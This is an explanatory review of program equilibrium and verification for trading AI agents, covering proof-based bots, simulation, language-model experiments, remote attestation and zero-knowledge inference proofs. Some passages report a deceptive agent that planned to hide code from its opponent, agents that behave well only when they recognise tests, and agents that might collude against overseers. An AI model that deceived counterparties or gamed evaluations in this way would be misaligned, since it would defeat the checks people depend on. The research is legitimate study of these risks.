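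Barasz and colleagues give the following argument about two DupocBots. Let A be "the seller's program cooperates" and B be "the buyer's program cooperates".

1. By the seller's code, if B has a proof, A is true. By the buyer's code, if A has a proof, B is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. Therefore, if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
4. The system can establish the first three steps just by examining the code, so it proves the statement in step 3.
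5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B".
6. Each search therefore finds the proof it needs, and both programs cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft. The two programs may be written in different languages, and Barasz and colleagues note that they may even use different formal systems, within limits. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) restates the argument and notes that it relies on the formal system being sound. If the system could prove falsehoods, DupocBot might cooperate with a program that defects.

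The same argument can also lead to defection. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", searches for a proof that the other program defects, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Two CupodBots both defect, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than DupocBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the six steps above shows that each finds a proof that the other defects. Searching for a proof of a statement can make the statement true, so the programmer has to choose a statement that would be good if true.

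CIMCIC, a close relative of DupocBot, avoids most of the logic that DupocBot needs. It searches for a proof that if it cooperates, the other program will too. The proof is trivial against an exact copy, because both halves of the statement describe the same behaviour. If the copy has a few extra spaces, the proof is only slightly longer.

DupocBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, getting 3 points when it could safely have defected for 5. Barasz and colleagues consider this a defect, so their PrudentBot adds a second test and cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails that test, so PrudentBot defects against it, while still cooperating with DupocBot and with copies of itself. The second proof needs a slightly stronger formal system. To prove that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot must prove that DupocBot's search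 fails, which requires an added axiom that the original system is consistent.

Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting CooperateBot is wise. A strategic opponent might pick at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. A program that defects against CooperateBot would then do worse when it faced the second program. A purchasing agent's principal may also not want to publish a program that takes advantage of any seller who ships unconditionally.

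### Searches that have to stop

Nobody could run DupocBot as described so far, because no general method can decide in finite time whether a statement has a proof. A practical version tries every proof up to some length, say *k* characters, and then stops.

The limit affects the outcome even in simple cases. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, consider CupodBot facing DefectBot. With a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot cannot find a proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets nothing. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

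Two DupocBots still cooperate when the length of their proofs is limited, provided the limits are large enough, and the limits need not be equal. This follows from a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Suppose the system can prove, for every sufficiently large *k*, that if P has a proof of at most *k* characters then P is true, where P may itself mention *k*. Then, once *k* is large enough, P does have a proof of at most *k* characters. The programs therefore don't need an endless chain of proofs about each other's proofs, which would not fit in *k* characters.

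Critch and colleagues listed the outcome of DupocBot playing against CupodBot as an open problem, and it stayed unsolved for years. In November 2026, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues solved it for one specific formal system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In that system, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever search limit the two programs share.

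Their argument relies on the two programs being mirror images, since swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot, and vice versa. Duclaux and colleagues designed their formal system to treat the two words alike, so swapping them in any valid proof gives another valid proof of exactly the same length. A proof search in the original match therefore succeeds only if the corresponding search in the mirrored match does.

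If DupocBot cooperated with CupodBot, CupodBot would defect, because its side of the match mirrors DupocBot's with every move reversed. But DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot must defect. By the same mirroring, CupodBot must cooperate.

CupodBot's cooperation means that the statement DupocBot was looking for is true. DupocBot defects anyway, because no proof of it is short enough. For two principals choosing between these programs, with large search limits, the points are:

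| | Buyer submits DupocBot | Buyer submits CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| Seller submits DupocBot | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| Seller submits CupodBot | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

Each principal does better with DupocBot than with CupodBot, whichever of the two the other submits. A principal who chose CupodBot because its description sounded friendlier would never reach mutual cooperation.

### Machine-checked results and their limits

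People find such programs hard to judge even when they are only a few lines long. Critch and colleagues also described DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's defection. They stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough search limit, it defects against every program. If DIMCID found a proof of its condition, it would defect, and the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, the other defects" would be true because DIMCID does not cooperate. Since finding a proof of the condition would make the condition true, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

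To guard against such mistakes, Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, the language that the travel agency's agent uses for its proofs in Ciliberto and colleagues' example. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, which contain about 11,000 theorems and lemmas, in about two months. Lean's core program checks every step, so it does not matter that an AI wrote the proofs. To rely on the results, a person has to trust Lean and an existing library of logic, and check that ten definitions mean what they should. This is much less work than reading all the code, but it still requires knowledge of mathematical logic.

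The outcome of some pairings is still unknown. One program in the collection, CupodTrollBot, defects only if it can prove that its opponent's text is CupodBot, and cooperates otherwise. Against DupocBot its search fails, so it cooperates. To confirm this, DupocBot must prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails, but a proof that no proof of *k* characters exists may itself take more than *k* characters. Both programs cooperate if that proof fits within DupocBot's limit, and DupocBot defects if it doesn't. Whether it fits depends on an open question about the lengths of proofs.

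Duclaux and colleagues also examined which equilibrium a population of programs might reach, a question the folk theorem leaves open. They took eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, and paired them at random in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Programs that scored above average became more common. From every random starting mix they tried, the population ended in full cooperation. DupocBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium. DefectBot could invade a population of only CooperateBots, but no program in the set outscored DupocBot in a population of DupocBots.

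This is some reason to expect cooperation rather than mutual defection, at least among programs like these. It doesn't show how agents would choose between $45 and $65, because the game had only two moves. The result also depends somewhat on which programs take part. When the researchers added two more programs, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation.

The proof-based approach is also hard to use in practice. A search through every text of up to a billion characters is finite, but no computer could finish it, and Duclaux and colleagues proved what their programs do rather than running them. A real program would search more efficiently, but Cooper and colleagues point out that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible.

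### Running the other program

An agent could instead run the other program and see what it does. The obvious way is for the agent to run the opponent's program with the agent's own code as input, then copy the result. This works against CooperateBot and DefectBot, but two agents that both do this never finish, because the seller's program runs the buyer's, which runs the seller's, and so on.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a small change, to make a program called GroundedFairBot:

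```
GroundedFairBot(other program):
    with probability e, cooperate
    otherwise, run the other program on my code and copy its move
```

When two copies meet, each run has a probability *e* of stopping the chain. The probability that the chain reaches *n* nested runs is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The expected number of nested runs is (1 − *e*)/*e*, which is 9 when *e* is 0.1 and 99 when *e* is 0.01. The last program in the chain cooperates without running the other, the program that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both programs always cooperate.

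GroundedFairBot resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. But GroundedFairBot plays its rounds in simulation and makes only one real move.

A larger *e* saves time but makes cheating more attractive. Suppose the seller submits GroundedFairBot and the buyer considers DefectBot. With probability *e*, the seller's program cooperates without looking and the buyer gets 5 points. Otherwise it runs DefectBot, copies its defection, and the buyer gets 1 point. The buyer's average is

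5*e* + 1(1 − *e*) = 1 + 4*e*.

The buyer could have earned 3 points by submitting GroundedFairBot too. DefectBot earns less than that if 1 + 4*e* is less than 3, that is, if *e* is below 1/2.

A buyer who defects only occasionally is harder to deter. Suppose the buyer's program defects with probability *q* each time it runs, and cooperates otherwise. The seller's program simulates it, but the random choice in the simulation is independent of the one in the real run, so the buyer's program may cooperate in the simulation and defect in reality.

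If *q* is small, both programs hardly ever defect in the same sale. With a probability of about *q*, the buyer defects while the seller cooperates, and the buyer gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. With a probability of about (1 − *e*)*q*, the seller's program simulates a defection and defects while the buyer cooperates, so the buyer gets 0 instead of 3. Occasional defection therefore raises the buyer's average score when 2 is greater than 3(1 − *e*), or when *e* is above 1/3.

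For any *q*, the buyer's exact average is

3 + (3*e* − 1)*q* − (1 − *e*)*q*².

When *e* is 1/3 or less, neither term after the 3 can be positive, so no *q* gives the buyer more than 3 points. This covers every program the buyer could submit, because the seller's program responds only to how often the buyer's program defects against it. When *e* is 0.4, always defecting would earn the buyer 2.6 points, but defecting one time in six would earn 3.017. That is only slightly more than 3, but it means the pair is not an equilibrium.

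The limit therefore depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) sets the payoff for defecting against a cooperator at 4 points rather than 5. Constant and occasional defection then both stop being advantageous at the same value of *e*, 2/3. With the bicycle payoffs, an *e* of 1/3 requires only two nested runs on average. A cautious seller might still choose a smaller value, because GroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot a fraction *e* of the time and gets nothing when it does. If each run takes a lot of computation, the repeated simulations are wasteful. Oesterheld suggests that software could recognise the pattern and work out the result without running every step.

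Simulation needs no proofs and works on programs that nobody can interpret, including neural networks. It depends only on a program's behaviour, so spacing and programming language do not matter. But GroundedFairBot, like DupocBot, cooperates with CooperateBot.

### What simulation cannot sustain

One simulated run is sometimes too little evidence. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a player with $3 who can keep the money or send it to a partner. Sending it doubles it to $6, and the partner can then return $4 or keep everything. If the partner returns $4 and keeps $2, both do better than with no transfer.

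Suppose the sender's program simulates the partner's program once, and sends the money only if the partner returns $4 in the simulation. A partner that keeps everything a quarter of the time passes this test three times in four. It averages $3 when it receives the money and $2.25 overall, which is more than the $2 it would get by always being fair. If the sender's program runs the test twice and requires a fair result both times, the same partner averages only $1.69 overall. Two tests are enough to make always being fair the partner's best choice. Both programs also halt without any random stopping, because the partner's program never runs the sender's.

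GroundedFairBot has a different problem when a deal has three parties, such as a buyer, a seller and a courier. Each program then has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 2 − 2*e* new ones on average. When *e* is below 1/2, that average is more than one, and the simulations can multiply faster than they stop.

Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose *e* is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. A program counts the numbers before the first one below *e*, and here there are three. It then simulates all the players with the first three numbers removed, then the first two, then the first one. Players whose list starts with 0.04 move at once, without simulating anyone. The others respond to the moves made before theirs, as in successive rounds of a repeated game, and the real move is the fourth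 round. Every chain of simulations ends at 0.04, so the process halts. The programs also need to store results they have already computed, since the expected running time would otherwise be infinite.

With a shared list, such programs can sustain nearly every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem, provided that each player gets strictly more than its minimax value. Players can also use shared random numbers to coordinate their moves, which allows some outcomes that independent choices cannot produce. However, the full guarantee requires all the programs to use the same list and the same *e*, which strangers' programs might not do. Oesterheld acknowledges this requirement as a disadvantage compared with the simpler GroundedFairBot. If the programs' values of *e* differ, they still halt, but their interaction no longer matches a repeated game.

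Without a shared list of random numbers, each program has to draw its own, and some agreements become impossible. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone takes 14 and leaves the others nothing. If two pirates both hire a lawyer, they can enforce a fair split that leaves everyone with 9, but a single pirate who hires one cannot stop a defector.

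Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using its own random numbers. The other two simulate it separately, so each detects a defection at most three times in four, and both hire a lawyer only 9 times in 16. The first pirate then averages 10.75 pieces, more than the 10 it would get by cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead of hiring a lawyer, it still averages about 10.66.

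More elaborate simulations do not remove the problem. Cooper and colleagues proved that, without shared random numbers, programs that learn about each other only by simulation cannot sustain the equal split of 10 each, provided none of them can punish another by refusing to halt. CliqueBots could sustain it, since each pirate's program would check the others' text. Using simulation to tolerate differences in spacing and style therefore rules out some deals among three or more parties, unless they first arrange a source of random numbers that all of them trust.

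### Programs that use different methods

Strangers who each want a robust program may choose different methods, so it matters whether DupocBot and GroundedFairBot cooperate with each other. Oesterheld proved that they do, by another use of Löb's theorem:

1. By DupocBot's code, if a proof exists that GroundedFairBot cooperates, DupocBot cooperates.
2. If DupocBot cooperates, so does GroundedFairBot, because it either cooperates without looking or copies DupocBot's move.
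3. Therefore, if a proof exists that GroundedFairBot cooperates, it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists. DupocBot finds it and cooperates, and so does GroundedFairBot.

CIMCIC cooperates with both. PrudentBot needs an adjustment, because GroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot a fraction *e* of the time and so fails PrudentBot's second test. PrudentBot can instead accept any program that defects against DefectBot with a probability of at least 1 − *e*, which is 90% when *e* is 0.1. After that change, any two of these four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium. CliqueBot defects against all of them.

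## Language models that inspect one another

DupocBot's few lines of code determine what it will do. But if the seller's agent is built on a language model, the buyer's agent could learn little from reading the files it runs on, even if the seller handed over all of them.

### Why weights are not readable source

The files contain a fairly short program and the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. The program does much the same arithmetic whatever the model has learned. Whether the agent will ship the bicycle depends on the weights, and nobody can locate a rule such as "if the buyer pays, ship" in them.

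Running a model on an exact input with its random choices fixed proves what it will output for that input, because the record of the computation is itself a proof. But a promise to ship whenever the buyer pays has to hold for every message a buyer might send, and for a large neural network no short proof covers them all. Models also usually pick each word at random from the likely ones, so the same message can lead to a shipment in one run but not in another. A new prompt or tool can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

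Comparing the files, as CliqueBot does, works no better. Two agents can be exact copies only if they have the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*). In the bicycle sale, the prompts have to differ because each contains a different limit.

One model also cannot easily take another as its input. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that if two models read each other, at least one has to read a model as large as itself or larger, whereas successful models are usually far larger than their inputs.

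In his interview with Oesterheld, Filan suggested reading the proof-based work more loosely, as a model of parties whose beliefs about each other are good but may fall short of proof. Researchers have tried to get around the problem either by having models write short programs that others can read or by giving agents limited information about each other.

### Programs that models write

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models can understand such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked the models whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

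OpenAI's o4-mini was right about 87.6% of the programs. It still scored 84.2% when the researchers replaced the names in the code with random strings, so that a label like "TitForTat" could not reveal the answer. Mistral Small scored 40.2%, worse than guessing, when it had to answer at once, and 79.7% when it reasoned step by step first. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict.

Even o4-mini misjudged about 30 of the 239 programs, and a trader would need to know more than the test covered. CooperateBot, tit for tat, and a program that cooperates for ten rounds and then keeps the bicycle would all count as cooperative. Newer models would probably score higher, but a high score would still not show how a program treats anyone who isn't a pure cooperator.

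Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents, both running on the model Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each agent described a strategy in words and turned it into Python code. The two programs received each other's code and played ten rounds. Each agent then reviewed the results and the other's program, and wrote a new program. Each match went through ten such cycles, and the researchers ran each pairing ten times.

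One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as the bicycle sale. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score. They told others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and a third group to mislead the opponent where that helped. GPT-4o then classified the programs:

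- Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation, and sometimes copied the opponent's logic.
- Deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation, and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency.
- Agents told only to maximise their score mixed attack and defence.

Deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. They and the score-maximisers took some advantage of cooperative agents, whose losses were moderate. Every type of agent scored best against cooperative opponents.

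One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to simulate its opponent's next move and choose the best reply. In a written plan that the opponent never saw, it proposed hiding the simulation behind a decoy function and a comment describing a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program contained neither the decoy nor the comment. Its function names were bland, but a careful reader could find the loop that predicted the opponent's move. A more capable model might hide such a loop better.

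The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first cycle and much less after that. The agents still reacted to each other, but they did so by rewriting their own programs between cycles. GPT-4o classed only 9.9% of later programs as independent of the opponent's previous one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat. A single sale has no earlier cycles to learn from, so these results apply less to the bicycle than to a firm that deals with the same supplier every week.

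To see which type would last, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the same kind of population simulation as Duclaux and colleagues. In the Coin Game, the score-maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could become all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on its starting mix. Readable code therefore did not guarantee that honest agents would take over.

In a smaller experiment with no deceptive programs, DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs that were meant to cooperate with similar programs. The two programs in each pair came from separate sessions and were not identical, so CliqueBots would have defected in their place. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. But the prompt also included tit for tat as a suggested fallback, so some of this cooperation may have been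 a response to earlier moves rather than to the other program's code.

### Acting on a belief about the other program

Duclaux and colleagues modelled agents that know something about each other but cannot read each other's code. Each agent is a program that receives a belief, a list of programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. It works out what it would do against each candidate, and cooperates if the candidates it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least *a*, a threshold called the program's caution.

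Suppose the buyer can submit only DupocBot or DefectBot, and the seller's program is a version of DupocBot with a caution of 0.7. The seller's program receives a signal that gives an 80% probability to the program the buyer actually submitted. If the buyer submits DupocBot, the signal gives DupocBot an 80% probability, and the seller's program cooperates. If the buyer switches to DefectBot, the signal gives DupocBot only a 20% probability, and the seller's program defects. The buyer would then get 1 point instead of 3, so it has no reason to switch.

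If the signal assigns the true program a probability of only 0.6, which is below 0.7, the seller's program defects even against DupocBot, and an honest pair fails to trade. Lowering the caution to 0.5 restores cooperation. But if it is lowered to 0.3, the buyer can submit DefectBot and take 5 points, because the seller's program cooperates when the probability of DupocBot is only 0.4. Unlike the original DupocBot, a program that acts on beliefs can be cheated.

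Duclaux and colleagues ran the model with the eight programs from their population simulation. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 (the signal reveals nothing) to 1 (it reveals the exact program). They tested one version in which the signal tended to confuse programs that behave alike and another in which it tended to confuse programs with similarly structured code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

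| Caution | Signal based on behaviour | Signal based on code structure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation emerged abruptly as transparency increased. With a caution of 0.8 and a signal based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no population settled on it once full cooperation was possible.

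These thresholds depend on an assumed answer to an open question about proof lengths, the same question that left DupocBot's match with CupodTrollBot undecided. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but so did some ranges of low transparency when the programs were more cautious. The programs also knew the complete list of candidates, which nobody has for a stranger's language model. Duclaux and colleagues expect more transparency to increase cooperation between advanced models too, but did not test any. They see such cooperation as partly a danger, because the agents might be cooperating against the people who oversee them.

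### Cooperation from a single number

Oesterheld and colleagues reduced the information further, to one number that indicates how different the two programs are. Suppose each principal chooses a threshold, and its program cooperates if the reported difference is at or below it. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both principals choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0, so the reported difference never exceeds 1 and both programs always cooperate.

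If the buyer lowers its threshold to 0.9, it defects 20% of the time. The gap is then 0.1, so the seller's program defects 10% of the time. When defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points, the buyer's average falls from 3 to 2.9, so the change leaves it worse off. When defecting earns 5 points, as in the bicycle sale, the average rises to 3.08, so the buyer would lower its threshold. A more sensitive measure of difference would solve this. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure, a single number is enough to support every outcome that gives each player more than its minimax value, just as full access to the code is.

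A natural measure of similarity also narrows the choice of equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that, in a class of symmetric games and under some conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium gives both sides the same payoff.

Neural networks needed preliminary training to learn this kind of cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma in which full cooperation scored −1 and full defection −5. In 26 runs of ordinary training, the pairs generally ended in mutual defection. When the researchers began by training each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation, and the average score over all 28 was −2.77.

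Kundu and colleagues tested how nine language models, most of them recent, respond to similarity scores. Each model played a single Prisoner's Dilemma after reading that it and the other player were, say, 70% similar. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. As the score rose from 0% to 100%, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating, completing the switch at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a score of 80%, but never at the highest scores.

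The models' written reasoning helps explain the differences. Some treated the score as the probability *m* that the other player would make the same move. Cooperating then earns 3*m* on average with the bicycle payoffs. If the other player would otherwise defect, defecting always earns 1, so cooperating is better when *m* is above 33%. If the other player would otherwise make the opposite move, defecting earns *m* + 5(1 − *m*) on average, so cooperating is better only when *m* is above 71%. Models made both assumptions, but the first was more common. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason that its choice could not affect the other player's, which makes defecting better at any score.

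Philosophers disagree about which reasoning is right, because an agent's choice is evidence of what a similar agent will do but does not cause it. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute by having principals choose the programs beforehand, because the choice of program affects the number the other program receives.

A bigger practical problem is that models responded to meaningless scores. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so even when Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or dice rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly treated such scores as noise, but sometimes cooperated when the score reached 100%. A dishonest seller's agent might therefore be able to win cooperation just by quoting a high score.

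Similarity scores based on real behaviour also depended heavily on the method. Kundu and colleagues compared models' answers on several sets of questions and had the models use the resulting scores in a game where mutual defection earned 1 point and mutual cooperation 2. The models averaged 1.73 points when the scores came from moral dilemmas, and 1.02 when they came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. When the models instead judged how similar they were from each other's exam answers and explanations, the average rose to 1.62, although the answers were no more alike than before.

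The best of these scores was about the same as the score for models that could sign contracts imposing payments, one of the mechanisms in *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models.

### What a principal can offer instead

A principal who wants to reassure a counterparty can submit a short program, share the agent's prompt, or let the counterparty test the agent.

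A short program suits the last step of a deal. Two models could haggle freely over the bicycle, and the seller could then submit a few lines of code that order the courier once $55 is in escrow. The buyer's agent and many people can analyse that code. It can't be used to judge whether a worn tyre deserves a discount, and it binds the seller only if the seller's model can't bypass it.

Sharing the prompt covers more of the agent's conduct, since it shows what the principal asked for. The seller would have to remove the $40 limit before sharing it. The evidence on whether this works is indirect. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's Coin Game, the deceptive agent's written plan revealed its trick far more clearly than its code did, so a counterparty who had seen the plan would have been warned. But an agent that expects others to read its instructions has a reason to leave such plans out, and the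 same prompt can produce different behaviour in a different model.

The buyer can make trial purchases in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where nothing has real effects, and see whether the seller's agent ships. The buyer doesn't need to understand the model's weights to do this, but does need to run many trials, because the agent's outputs vary. An agent that fails to ship in 5% of deals has a 36% chance of passing 20 independent tests, and it takes 59 tests to bring that chance below 5%.

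No number of tests is enough if the agent can recognise them. Suppose the seller's agent notices that test orders come from accounts with no history and go to addresses that don't exist. It can ship every test order, earning a perfect record, and still keep the bicycle in the real sale. Duclaux and colleagues proved a general version of this. If each side can change what its program does in the real deal without changing what the other side observes, the only stable outcomes (leaving aside random strategies) are those of the original game, where neither side can observe the other's program. In the bicycle sale, that means mutual defection.

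GroundedFairBot does not have this problem, because the program it simulates receives the same input as it would in an actual transaction. Language models receive far more context, and any odd detail in it might reveal a test. A platform could mix test orders into an agent's ordinary business, with real payments and plausible addresses, so that cheating always carried some risk of detection. Even then, the principal could replace the agent after it passed the tests, just as a principal could publish one program or prompt and run another.

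## Proving which program is running

The seller could publish DupocBot, let the buyer's agent study it, and then run DefectBot when the money arrives. Program equilibrium assumes this can't happen. But over a network, the buyer's agent sees only messages, and a dishonest program can send the same messages as an honest one until it cheats. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) notes that even good replies are unreliable evidence of which model wrote them. The buyer needs evidence from the seller's hardware, a mathematical proof about the seller's computation, or a way to repeat some of that computation.

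### A signed report from the chip

Remote attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it has loaded. To use it, the seller runs its program in a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates even from the machine's own operating system. For the bicycle sale, the procedure would be:

1. The seller publishes the source code of its shipping program. The buyer's agent compiles the code and computes a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
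2. The seller starts the program in the isolated environment. As the program loads, the hardware computes its hash, called the measurement.
3. The buyer's agent sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement and the nonce, with a key that the seller cannot read.
5. The buyer's agent checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurement with its own hash.

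Without the nonce, the seller could replay a report from a day when it ran the honest program. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) gives this as the reason for including a nonce. The comparison in step 5 also needs a reproducible build, in which the same source code always compiles to exactly the same file. If the compiler inserts the date, for example, building the same code on different days will produce different hashes.

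The signature is convincing because the key comes from the chip's manufacturer. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how NVIDIA does this for its graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large models. NVIDIA fuses a secret into each GPU, which combines it with measurements of its own firmware to derive the key that signs reports. A chain of five certificates connects that key to NVIDIA.

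A report can also cover a particular reply if the program adds a hash of the message it received and the answer it gave. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes 210 attempts to change a line of the program, a byte of the report or the reply itself. The checks caught every one. Running the program inside the isolated environment made replies 25% to 38% slower. Each report took about a tenth of a second to produce and five thousandths of a second to check.

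The seller doesn't have to publish everything. Jin and colleagues measure a public program that contains a safety filter. That program then loads the developer's private agent and controls its inputs and outputs. A bicycle seller could similarly publish a program that orders the courier whenever it takes payment, but keep the prompt with the $40 limit secret.

### What attestation covers, and whom the buyer still trusts

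A language model usually runs on a GPU alongside an ordinary processor, so the buyer needs a report from each. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that provides both reports and encrypts the links between the chips, which protects the weights, the prompt and the generated text. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) extends the measurements to the agent's code, its model, its policy, the user's input and the result. With such a system, the buyer could confirm that a particular model produced the message "I accept $55".

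This works only if the model itself runs inside the protected hardware. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the program called GPT-5.1 through an outside service. The program's reports could show which service it had called, but the user still had to trust that service to run the right model.

The buyer also has to trust the companies behind the hardware. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) lists what its users must trust: Intel's and NVIDIA's protections, Intel's service for checking reports, and standard cryptography. They don't have to trust the machine's owner, its operating system or the network. Someone buying a bicycle would probably find it easier to trust Intel and NVIDIA than an unknown seller, but a company negotiating with one of those chipmakers might not.

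The protections also have known gaps. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 did not protect its main memory or the direct links between GPUs, and the next generation added encryption for both. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that, by NVIDIA's own description, the H100's protections do not cover sophisticated physical attacks. Many designs also do not cover some side channels, which leak information through signals such as timing or power use.

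Physical attacks matter more here than when a customer rents a machine from a large cloud company, because the seller has a reason to tamper with the machine and may keep it at home. Anyone who extracted a signing key could sign reports about software that never ran. The buyer could reduce this risk by insisting on a machine in a third party's data centre.

### A proof that the answer follows from the weights

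A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. To use one for a language model, the seller first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which is a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each reply, the seller proves that the committed weights produce that reply from the input. The buyer can check the proof on an ordinary computer without having the weights or trusting a chipmaker.

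The check can be much shorter than the computation because of methods such as sumcheck. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. Suppose the seller has committed to the numbers 1, 3, 2 and 5 and claims that they add up to 11. These are the values of

*g*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + *x* + 2*y* + *xy*

when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The check has four steps:

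1. The seller adds the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and sends the result, 4 + 3*x*. The buyer sets *x* to 0 and then 1, gets 4 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 11.
2. The buyer picks a random *x*, say 6, where the seller's formula gives 22.
3. The seller sends *g*(6, *y*), which is 7 + 8*y*. The buyer confirms that its values at 0 and 1, which are 7 and 15, add up to 22.
4. The buyer picks a random *y*, say 4, where this formula gives 39. The seller uses the commitment to prove that *g*(6, 4) really is 39.

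A seller who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula in step 1. Two different straight lines meet at at most one point, so the false formula almost certainly gives the wrong value at the buyer's random *x*. The seller then has to defend that wrong value and will almost certainly fail the last step. Four numbers are easier to add directly, but a sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds. In practice, a hash of the earlier messages supplies the random numbers, so anyone can check the finished proof later.

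Other operations use lookup tables, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). The prover shows that every input-output pair it used appears in a table of correct pairs.

Such proofs need exact arithmetic, which language models don't normally use. Computers usually round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and the seller must run that version. On a standard set of texts, the whole-number model's first choice of the next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original's 86.3% of the time. On two tests of knowledge and arithmetic, whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

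The table gives approximate proving speeds from Xia and colleagues, Solberg, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The systems used different hardware, input lengths and levels of security, so only large differences in speed are meaningful.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 |
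| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 2.9 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 44 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 |
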